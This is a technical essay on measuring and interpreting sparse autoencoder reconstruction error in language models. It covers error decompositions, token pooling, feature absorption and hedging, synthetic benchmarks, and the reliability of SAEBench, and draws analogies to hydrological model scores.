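For SAEs with about 60 active latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the number of latents, W, increased. The total error fell towards a higher floor. The version of the paper published in 2025 gives the total unexplained fraction as 0.186 + 2.708 W^−0.317 and the nonlinear part as 0.122. Engels and colleagues attribute the part that shrinks with W to absent features, which a larger dictionary would learn. The difference between the two floors, 0.064, is linear error that would remain at any size. Putting three dictionary sizes into the formula gives:

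| Latents | Absent features | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.251 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |

If γ is 1 and the mean offset is 0, the total is 1 − ρ² and the three columns before it split up the directional error. Making the dictionary 64 times larger removes about three-quarters of the error from absent features but less than a third of the total. However, the floors are extrapolated from the available SAEs, and the nonlinear part decreased somewhat with width at other layers.

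Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each of the two regression components. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. The squared length of the nonlinear part was also harder to predict. These differences are consistent with the nonlinear part containing fewer unlearned features, but the first two come from a single original SAE and aren't large.

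The linear and nonlinear parts were much more alike in their effect on the language model. Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction separately and measured how much of the lost next-token performance it restored. Each restored roughly as much as its size would suggest, the linear part perhaps slightly more. Nonlinear error at this layer therefore did harm the model's predictions. A unit of directional error did similar damage in either part, whereas pure changes of length did almost none in Gurnee's tests on GPT-2.

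It is less certain what nonlinear error represents. Engels and colleagues suggest that it consists mostly of errors the SAE makes in estimating the features it has learned, while linear error consists mostly of absent features and a dense component. But the activation x is a linear function of itself, so the nonlinear part of x − x̂ is the nonlinear part of the reconstruction x̂ with its sign reversed. An SAE can produce this error even if it estimates every learned feature correctly, because when features overlap, correctly picking out some and omitting the others is already a nonlinear operation.

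Engels and colleagues made artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and imitated an imperfect SAE by omitting some of the features, with no other error. Nonlinear error still appeared, and was largest when an intermediate share of the features was missing. The method worked much better on artificial activations made from a real SAE's latents, where its estimates of introduced error and dense structure had correlations of 0.90 and 0.98 with the amounts of noise the researchers had added. The interpretation is plausible if real features resemble SAE latents, but the split doesn't identify causes by itself.

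O'Neill and colleagues applied the same analysis to their medical SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. These explained 15–20% more variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs, and both the length and the vector of their errors were less linearly predictable. They conclude that an SAE restricted to one subject learns more of that subject's linear features and leaves a smaller, more nonlinear error. The smaller error is good evidence that specialising helped, but the drop in predictability is weaker evidence about the error's composition, because a lower 1 − ρ² also lowers the minimum predictability. O'Neill and colleagues also report a higher nonlinear unexplained fraction. If both sets of SAEs were tested on the same text, this would mean that the whole improvement came from the linear part.

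Specialising an SAE changes which features it has room for, but making it larger seems to leave the same tokens hard to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues compared Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths at layer 20, and could predict much of the variation in a larger SAE's squared error by multiplying a smaller SAE's error on each token by a constant. The linear part of the error shrank as the SAEs grew, while the nonlinear part stayed mostly constant, even on individual tokens.

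## How pooling over tokens changes the terms

Some tokens are much harder to reconstruct than others, but b, α, ρ and R² each combine all the tokens into one number. Tokens whose activations have large norms count most, so a small group of them can determine that number.

Suppose 1% of tokens have activations with a squared length of 10,000, and an SAE reconstructs them exactly. The other 99% have a squared length of 100, and the SAE's squared error on each of them is 30, or 30% of the squared length. Averaged over all tokens, the squared error is 0.99 × 30 = 29.7 and the squared length is 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 100 = 199. The pooled uncentred error is 29.7/199, or 15%. This is half the error on a typical token because the rare tokens contribute half of the total squared length but no error.

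Centring would change little here. Even if all the long activations were identical, they would move the mean by only 1, which is a tenth of the length of an ordinary activation (10).

### Correlation and average cosine similarity

SAE papers usually report cosine similarity as an average over tokens, which isn't the same as ρ. Let θ be the angle between the centred activation u and the centred reconstruction v on one token. Then:

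ρ = avg(‖u‖ ‖v‖ cos θ) / (σs)

This is the product of two factors. The first is the average of the cosines weighted by ‖u‖ ‖v‖, so tokens with large norms count most. The second is avg(‖u‖ ‖v‖) / (σs), which is at most 1 and reaches 1 only when the ratio ‖v‖/‖u‖ is the same on every token.

The weights alone can make ρ differ substantially from the average cosine. In the example above, suppose the activations average zero and each reconstruction has the length that minimizes error for its direction. The cosine is then √0.7, or 0.84, on ordinary tokens and 1 on the rare ones. The average cosine is 0.84, but ρ is 0.92.

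The other factor lowers ρ when lengths are uneven. Suppose every activation has length 1 and every reconstruction points in the right direction, but half of the reconstructions have length 1.5 and the other half 0.5. The average cosine is 1 and ρ is 0.89. The unexplained fraction is 0.25, of which 0.05 is conditional bias and 0.20 is directional error in Murphy's split. "Directional error" refers to the direction of the long vector made by joining all the tokens together, so it can include errors of length on individual tokens.

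In Gurnee's test on GPT-2's residual stream, changing the lengths of activations did almost no harm, so some of the directional error measured by 1 − ρ² could be nearly harmless to the model. The average cosine leaves that part out. For this purpose, the cosine should use the raw vectors, because the model's normalisation step acts on the whole activation.

### Scale ratio and average length ratio

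The squared scale ratio, α², is the average of the tokens' squared length ratios, weighted by ‖u‖². In the same example, α is 0.92, while the unweighted average of the length ratios is 0.84.

An L1 penalty tends to widen this gap because weak features lose a larger share of their strength. With Wright and Sharkey's settings, features of strength 10 and 1 kept 95% and 49% of their strength. If each appears alone on one token, the length ratios average 0.72, but pooling the squared lengths gives 0.95, so the weaker token's shrinkage barely affects the pooled ratio.

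The pooled γ has the same weakness. Its reciprocal is the average of 1/γ over tokens, weighted by the squared length of each token's reconstruction. If a few tokens with long reconstructions have 75% of the weight and a γ of 1.05, and all the others have a γ of 0.80, the pooled γ is 0.97, which suggests a shrinkage of 3% even though nearly every token's shrinkage is 20%.

| Question | Measure to use |
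|---|---|
| How much squared error would one rescaling remove? | Pooled α and ρ |
| Does a typical reconstruction point the right way? | Average or median cosine per token |
| Does a typical reconstruction have a realistic length? | Spread of length ratios over tokens |

Murphy's formula doesn't work with averages over tokens. In the opening example, using the average cosine for ρ and the average length ratio for α gives an unexplained fraction of 0.30, twice the pooled value.

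### Giving every token the same weight

Another option is to divide each token's squared error by its own squared length and then average. Hydrologists do something similar when they average a model's Nash–Sutcliffe scores over many rivers, since each score divides by the variance of its own river. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, prove that the prediction with the best average score generally differs from the one that minimizes squared error. The expected value minimizes squared error, while the best average score comes from a weighted expected value in which outcomes with little spread count more.

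In an SAE, the difference can look like shrinkage. Suppose a one-coordinate activation takes the values 1, 3, −1 and −3 equally often, and the SAE can detect its sign but not its size. To minimise squared error, the SAE should output 2 or −2, which gives γ = 1. To minimise squared error divided by squared length, it should output 1.2 or −1.2, which gives γ = 0.6 even though there is no sparsity penalty. SharedSAE's training loss divides each token's squared error by its squared length, so a low γ in such an SAE would be weak evidence of feature suppression.

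Tyralis and Papacharalampous also show that the two targets can converge as series get longer, roughly when the spread is nearly constant. The corresponding case for an SAE is a layer where all tokens have activation vectors of similar length, so the choice between the two targets hardly matters.

In their paper on Kling–Gupta regression, Tyralis and Papacharalampous credit Williams with showing empirically that both hydrological scores change meaning when applied to many rivers at once. Williams recommended measures in the original units, such as root mean squared error. Clark and colleagues reply that these measures have the same problem, because they also mix differences in accuracy with differences in how much the rivers vary.

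The reply seems right for SAEs too, since raw squared error and R² both depend on how much the activations vary. Reporting the variance with either number lets readers calculate the other.

### Scores that are higher than all their parts

A pooled score can be higher than the score of any group of tokens in the pool. In *The divide and measure nonconformity*, Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024) describe a river model that scores 0.77 on one part of the record and 0.75 on another that contains a large flood. It scores 0.80 on the two parts together.

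An invented SAE shows how much pooling can change the terms. A one-coordinate activation is −1 and 1 on two prose tokens, and 3 and 5 on two code tokens. The SAE's single latent fires only on code, so the SAE outputs 0 for prose and 4 for code.

| Tokens | Average squared error | Variance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Code | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 1 | 5 | 0.80 |

Within each kind of text, the SAE does no better than the mean. Its score of 0.80 comes entirely from separating prose from code. Over all four tokens, α and ρ are both 0.89, but within each group α is 0 and ρ is undefined.

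This happens because the total variance equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between their means. The squared error has no such between-group term, so pooling enlarges only the denominator. For the same reason, the pooled score can never be lower than the worst group's score, as Klotz and colleagues prove. They find that Kling–Gupta efficiency behaves similarly in practice, while the pooled mean squared error always lies between the lowest and highest group values.

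Klotz and colleagues divide every part's error by one fixed variance, taken from the training period, to make the parts comparable. They tried this on a river in a dry region, where the usual score was above 0.7 for the whole test period but below 0 in four of the years. With the fixed variance, the yearly scores varied less and the overall score fell within their range.

They don't consider the fixed version more correct, and the SAE example supports them. Dividing by the overall variance of 5 gives 0.80 for both prose and code, even though the SAE captures none of the variation within either. Dividing by a group's own variance shows how well the SAE reconstructs differences within that group, while dividing by a shared variance shows how much the group adds to the total error.

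### A few extreme values can decide the score

Hydrologists have also measured how much a score depends on which days are in the record. *How many models do we need to simulate hydrologic processes* (Knoben, Raman and colleagues, 2025) summarises several earlier results. In one basin, 10 of about 4,000 time steps contributed some 70% of a model's total error. In 2021 Martyn Clark and co-workers used resampling to estimate the uncertainty of scores in 671 US basins. For most basins, the intervals around both Nash–Sutcliffe and Kling–Gupta efficiency were wider than 0.10, although researchers often treat much smaller differences as meaningful.

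Knoben and colleagues then compared 36 models on 559 basins. Almost every model had the best score on at least one basin. But when they counted every model within the best model's uncertainty interval as equally good, four models were enough to cover 95% of the basins.

That may overstate how similar the models are. Models tested on the same years tend to do badly in the same years, so the difference between two scores can be more certain than either score. Large differences are visible anyway. In *Benchmarking large-domain model performance under sampling uncertainty*, Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues compared the US National Water Model with simple benchmarks in about 4,900 basins. The model was clearly better or clearly worse in most of them.

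### Very long activations on first tokens

In some language models, the first token of every text has an enormous activation. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a 2026 post by chanind-goodfire from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives activation lengths for one layer of two small models. The table shows how the first token would affect the pooled error in a text of 1,024 tokens, based on these lengths and assuming that all the other tokens have equal activation lengths and an error of 30%.

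| | Gemma-2-2b | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of first token ÷ ordinary length | 13.7 | 54.8 |
| First token's share of total squared length | 16% | 75% |
| Pooled error if the first token's error is 0% | 25% | 8% |
| Pooled error if the first token's error is 60% | 35% | 52% |

In the Qwen column, one token in a thousand moves the score from excellent to poor. Centring doesn't prevent this, because that token shifts the mean by only about 5% of an ordinary activation's length.

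A few dominant directions can inflate the score in a similar way, as in Delisle and Tan's Qwen example. If the variance along these directions comes from first tokens, removing those tokens solves the problem. But if ordinary tokens also vary greatly along them, the directions need a separate score.

### An error that a standard benchmark misses

The Goodfire experiment shows why discarding first tokens can also be a mistake. It tested how far low-precision arithmetic could reduce the memory needed to train an SAE. Adam, the training algorithm, keeps running averages for every parameter, and chanind-goodfire stored these in 8 bits instead of 32. chanind-goodfire also stored the weights in 16 bits, which had almost no effect on its own. None of the SAEs were trained on first tokens.

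| Gemma-2-2b, 32,768 latents | Full precision | 8-bit averages |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance on the training distribution | 0.815 | 0.806 |
| Change in probing score | – | −0.0027 |
| Error on first tokens, relative to full precision | 1 | 23.5 |

The probing score comes from SAEBench and measures how well a few latents classify texts, averaged over 113 tasks. Scores for full-precision SAEs that differed only in random seed varied by 0.0056, so the benchmark couldn't detect a change of 0.0027. But the error on first tokens was more than 20 times as large.

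Another group of tokens left out of training had smaller activations than usual, and no low-precision method raised the error on them by more than 24%, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the failure. Changing how the optimiser rounds its averages reduced the penalty on first tokens from 23.5 times to 2.1 times and added about 1.6% to the training time.

The exact figure probably won't carry over to other models. On Qwen the penalty was 5.6 times, although its first tokens are much longer. The test also measures how an SAE extrapolates to inputs it never trained on. A researcher who skips first tokens when using the SAE can probably ignore the result. The post reports only the total error, so it is unclear whether the bad reconstructions were too long, too short or pointing the wrong way. Computing α and ρ for first tokens alone would help distinguish these cases.

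### Reporting the terms by group

Researchers should decide which tokens to separate before they look at the errors, since removing the worst reconstructions would improve any score. They can decide using only position and activation length. A reasonable rule is to separate the first token, other special tokens, and any token whose activation is more than ten times the median length. Researchers then need to recalculate the means and variances without those tokens.

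The separated tokens should still get a row in the results, next to rows for kinds of text such as prose, code and chat. Each row can give the group's share of the tokens and of the total squared error, along with its own b, α and ρ. Centring should use the group's own mean, because otherwise the distance between groups counts as accuracy, as it did for the SAE with one latent. These rows can also show offsets that cancel in the pooled b.

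This takes little extra work, because a program can keep the six running totals separately for each group.

Keeping the totals for each document also means that uncertainty intervals take little compute. A program draws as many documents as the original sample has, at random and with replacement. It adds up their totals, computes the terms, and repeats this 1,000 times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of each term are the ends of its interval. Gründemann and colleagues use the same procedure for rivers, drawing whole years because they treat one year as independent of the next.

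Drawing single tokens instead of whole documents would make the intervals too narrow, because tokens in one document share a subject and a style. Suppose each document has 1,000 tokens, and the errors on any two tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.01. The variance of the average error is about 11 times what it would be for independent tokens, so the interval should be about 3.3 times as wide.

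To compare two SAEs, the program should use the same draws for both and report an interval for the difference. A document that is hard for one SAE to reconstruct is often hard for the other, so much of that shared variation cancels in the difference.

Resampling can't account for tokens that never appear in the sample. If a kind of extreme activation occurs in one document out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 documents has about a 90% chance of missing it. The interval may then be narrow and still exclude the true value. It is safer to search a larger body of text for the activations with the largest norms and test the SAE on those directly.

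## Accurate reconstructions from the wrong dictionary

The terms of both splits depend only on the activations and their reconstructions, and a reconstruction is a sum of contributions from the latents. Two SAEs that produce the same reconstruction on every token have the same b, α and ρ, even if their latents have nothing in common. Some faults in the latents therefore leave every error term unchanged, and others lower the error.

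### One latent for two features

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, each with strength 1, and always appear together. An SAE with one latent per feature reconstructs the activation as d₁ + d₂. An SAE with a single latent of direction (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and activation √2 produces the same vector. Both have b = 0 and α = ρ = 1, but only the first separates the features. Training favors the second because using one latent instead of two halves L0 and lowers the sum of the latent activations from 2 to 1.41.

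If the two features always appear together, it is debatable whether merging them is a mistake, since no amount of data could distinguish them. If one sometimes appears without the other, merging them is a mistake. When the first feature appears alone, the merged latent outputs half of each feature, and the squared error is half of the activation's squared length. But if this happens on only one in 100 of the tokens where either feature appears, it adds about 0.25% to the pooled error, which is too little to notice.

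*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* argues that the sparse-reconstruction objective can reward merging. More data or a better encoder wouldn't necessarily prevent merging.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some tokens where it should, and a more specific latent represents the general feature instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in a Gemma Scope SAE. One latent fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent is only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but its activation is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name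 the first letter, but had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from it.

Their proof that training favours absorption uses a parent feature with direction d₁ and a child feature with a perpendicular direction d₂. The child appears only when the parent does. The number δ sets the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

| | Parent latent | Child latent |
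|---|---|---|
| Encoder direction | d₁ − δd₂ | d₂ |
| Decoder direction | d₁ | d₂ + δd₁ |
| Activation when only the parent is present | 1 | 0 |
| Activation when both are present | 1 − δ | 1 |

When both features are present, the output is (1 − δ)d₁ + d₂ + δd₁, which equals d₁ + d₂ for any δ. The reconstruction is always perfect, but the sum of the activations falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1, so an L1 penalty pushes δ towards 1.

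In the proof, the child's decoder direction can grow longer than one, which standard SAEs don't allow. The conclusion still holds with the length fixed at one, but the child latent then has to output √(1 + δ²), and the sum falls only from 2 to 1.41. In one of the paper's toy SAEs, the two latents output 0.22 and 1.27 when both features had strength 1, as expected for δ = 0.78.

Absorption changes none of the error terms in this idealised case. In a real L1 SAE, it should slightly reduce the conditional bias, because the penalty shrinks each active latent by λ/2 and absorption leaves fewer latents active. If λ/2 is 0.1, complete absorption halves the squared error on tokens with both features, from 0.02 to 0.01, and raises γ on those tokens from 0.90 to 0.93. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the k latents to represent something else, which can lower the directional error.

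Absorption raises the directional error only when the relative strengths of the parent and child features vary, because the child latent adds the parent feature in a fixed proportion to the child feature. In the paper's toy models, SAEs compensated through partial absorption, in which the parent latent fires weakly to add the rest of the parent feature.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it ignores cases where the parent latent fires weakly or several latents jointly represent its feature. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Wider SAEs also tend to reconstruct better, so widening an SAE may reduce the error while making absorption worse.

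### Feature hedging

Feature hedging happens when an SAE has too few latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that a latent can then reduce squared error by mixing in a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. In one of their examples, the parent appears alone on 30% of tokens and with the child on 10%. The SAE has only one latent, with the same encoder and decoder direction. If there are no biases and the other 60% of activations are zero, the terms of Murphy's split are:

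| | Latent matches the parent | Latent with the lowest squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the parent | 1 | 0.96 |
| Cosine with the child | 0 | 0.29 |
| Mean term, b² | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| Conditional bias | 0 | 0 |
| Directional error | 0.273 | 0.210 |
| R² | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The latent that matches the parent has no error when the parent is alone and a squared error of 1 when the child is also present. The mixed latent has squared errors of 0.08 and 0.45 in these two cases, but its average error is lower. Hedging therefore lowers the directional error and, in this example, the mean term. The missing child still leaves a large directional error, but the split doesn't show that the parent's latent is contaminated.

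A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help in this case, because mixing in some of the child doesn't make the latent fire more often. If the correlation is negative, the latent takes on a negative amount of the other feature.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose some of their components along the new latents' directions. This loss was larger than expected for random directions at every width from 128 to 65,536, and much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. Making an SAE narrower to avoid absorption therefore makes hedging worse. Matryoshka SAEs have the same problem because each of their small inner dictionaries must reconstruct the input on its own.

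### Artificial activations with known features

On artificial data, researchers can check directly whether an SAE has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with 20 features active on average. They gave their SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0. In the more realistic version of the data, some features were up to about 20,000 times as frequent as others.

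| | Explained variance | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.71 | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | 0.71 | 7–9% |

The SAEs explained 71% of the variance while recovering 9% of the features, partly because the features they found were almost all among the most frequent. With these frequencies, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of the variance, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%.

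It is more worrying that the designs tied on explained variance. The TopK SAE had good directions for almost everything that affects the score, so its remaining error must have come mostly from choosing the wrong latents or strengths. The other SAEs lacked many of those directions. Since explained variance was equal and none of these designs penalises magnitudes, the directional error was probably about the same too.

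TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally frequent. The BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

The test has unusually many active features for its number of dimensions. Even if an encoder used the true directions, interference from the other active features would have a standard deviation of about 0.5, compared with a typical signal of 1, so dozens of absent features would score as high as one that was present. In Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, the interference would be a little over half as large. The recovery rates may therefore not carry over to language models.

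SynthSAEBench is larger and more structured, with 16,384 correlated features, many of which form hierarchies. The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents because real SAEs are probably also too narrow. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at a range of sparsities, with five random seeds for each.

Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance but poor latents. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, with an F1 of about 0.88, despite reconstructing poorly. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a latent fires on most tokens that have its feature and few that don't. Ordinary supervised classifiers reached 0.974, so the information needed to detect the features more accurately was present.

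When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the benchmark to represent the features in fewer dimensions, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well. Stronger correlations between features also raised explained variance for most designs and slightly lowered F1, as one would expect from hedging.

However, Korznikov and colleagues ran eight of their own SAEs on the same benchmark, and these ranked in nearly the same order on explained variance and feature recovery. Explained variance ranged from 0.77 to 0.95, and feature recovery, measured by cosine similarity, ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. Their Matryoshka SAEs were the worst on both. The two papers used different training settings and different measures of recovery, so it is hard to say how often SAEs reconstruct well without learning good latents.

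### Random dictionaries on a real model

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones. These are their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on Gemma 2 2B:

| | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
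| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random directions | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing again uses the best single latent, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same. In another test, a language model predicted where a latent fires from a short description of the latent. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the one kept near its random start.

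Random directions do this well partly because the SAE has so many available and can use a different 160 or so for each token. A fixed set of 160 would capture about 7% of the variance, but the SAE explained 43% with directions drawn uniformly at random. The 57% in the table comes from random directions that follow the covariance of real activations.

The directions in the SAE kept near its random start are only partly random. Each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so up to 36% of its squared length could come from training, and a latent could reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its start. The fully fixed versions are better controls, and in this table they did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing.

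Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs did significantly better than those with random dictionaries on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each comparison used only three seeds, so a real difference could easily go undetected. Explained variance still distinguished trained dictionaries from random ones more reliably than the two practical tests did, so the study is stronger evidence against those tests than against reconstruction error.

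### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE discovers something real about a model, training it again from a different random seed should give a similar dictionary. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, matched each latent to the closest one from another run and averaged the cosine similarities. On a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the agreement between TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. The dictionary must have kept changing substantially while the loss was nearly flat, so stopping training when the error stopped falling would have been far too early.

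*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more extreme case. With limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries was within 1.5% of the random value. Longer training raised this similarity, but agreement in when latents fire lagged behind.

*Position* (2025), which argues that the field should prioritize consistent features, finds that TopK SAEs can reach high agreement with suitable training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds both a large set of stable latents and a set of unstable ones across models, layers and dictionary sizes. The stable share collapsed when the SAEs were trained on a transformer with random weights, so stability seems to depend on what the model has learned. The HierarchicalTopK variant was more stable than TopK but explained less variance,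 so choosing the SAE with the lower error would have meant choosing the less stable one.

Agreement doesn't prove that a dictionary is right, though. If the training objective rewards absorption, two runs may well absorb the same features.

### How reliable are the practical tests?

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most earlier work had judged SAEs by proxies of "unclear practical relevance". They found that gains on these proxies don't reliably carry over to practical tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* supports this finding. It reports that newer designs reconstruct better at a given sparsity, but that this doesn't seem to have improved probing under difficult conditions.

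The practical tests have problems of their own. Chanin ran SAEBench five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed of the evaluation, and worked out how large a difference between two single runs has to be before it means anything:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing with 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
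| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Chanin advises against the last two tests, which remove the latents most associated with a concept and measure whether the effects are confined to it. With 500 latents removed, both scores got worse as SAEs trained on more data, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. The tables in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) show a similar pattern. In one configuration, ten times as much training data raised the share of the model's performance that the SAE recovered from 0.945 to 0.961, but the score for removing spurious correlations fell from 0.23 to −0.08.

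Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the four variants with confidence, and four of those were reconstruction measures. The rankings from different measures had an average correlation of 0.44 when the SAEs were very different, but only 0.08 when they were similar.

This weakens the case against reconstruction error somewhat. When practical tests barely agree with one another, no proxy can agree with all of them, so noise in the tests may explain some of the cases where better reconstruction didn't improve the results. But a precise measure can still measure the wrong thing, as the Matching Pursuit SAEs show. Chanin makes the same point about benchmarks in general, and so also checks them against artificial data with known features.

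### The case for measuring reconstruction

Reconstruction error takes little compute to measure, needs no labelled data and doesn't vary much from one checkpoint to the next. It is a good way to catch a failed training run or a badly chosen setting, even if we can't use it to pick the best dictionary.

Reconstruction error also limits what an SAE can be used for. Even if the latents are good, replacing an activation with its reconstruction changes the model's output when the reconstruction leaves out something the later layers need.

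A common remedy is to add the error back to the reconstruction, as Chanin and colleagues did in their absorption experiments. This restores the original activation exactly, so the model behaves as usual until someone changes a latent. But whatever the SAE failed to capture, including features it has no latent for, reaches the later layers through an error vector that nobody has interpreted. If the SAE's R² is 0.85, that vector carries 15% of the variance, and an explanation in terms of latents leaves out whatever the model does with it.
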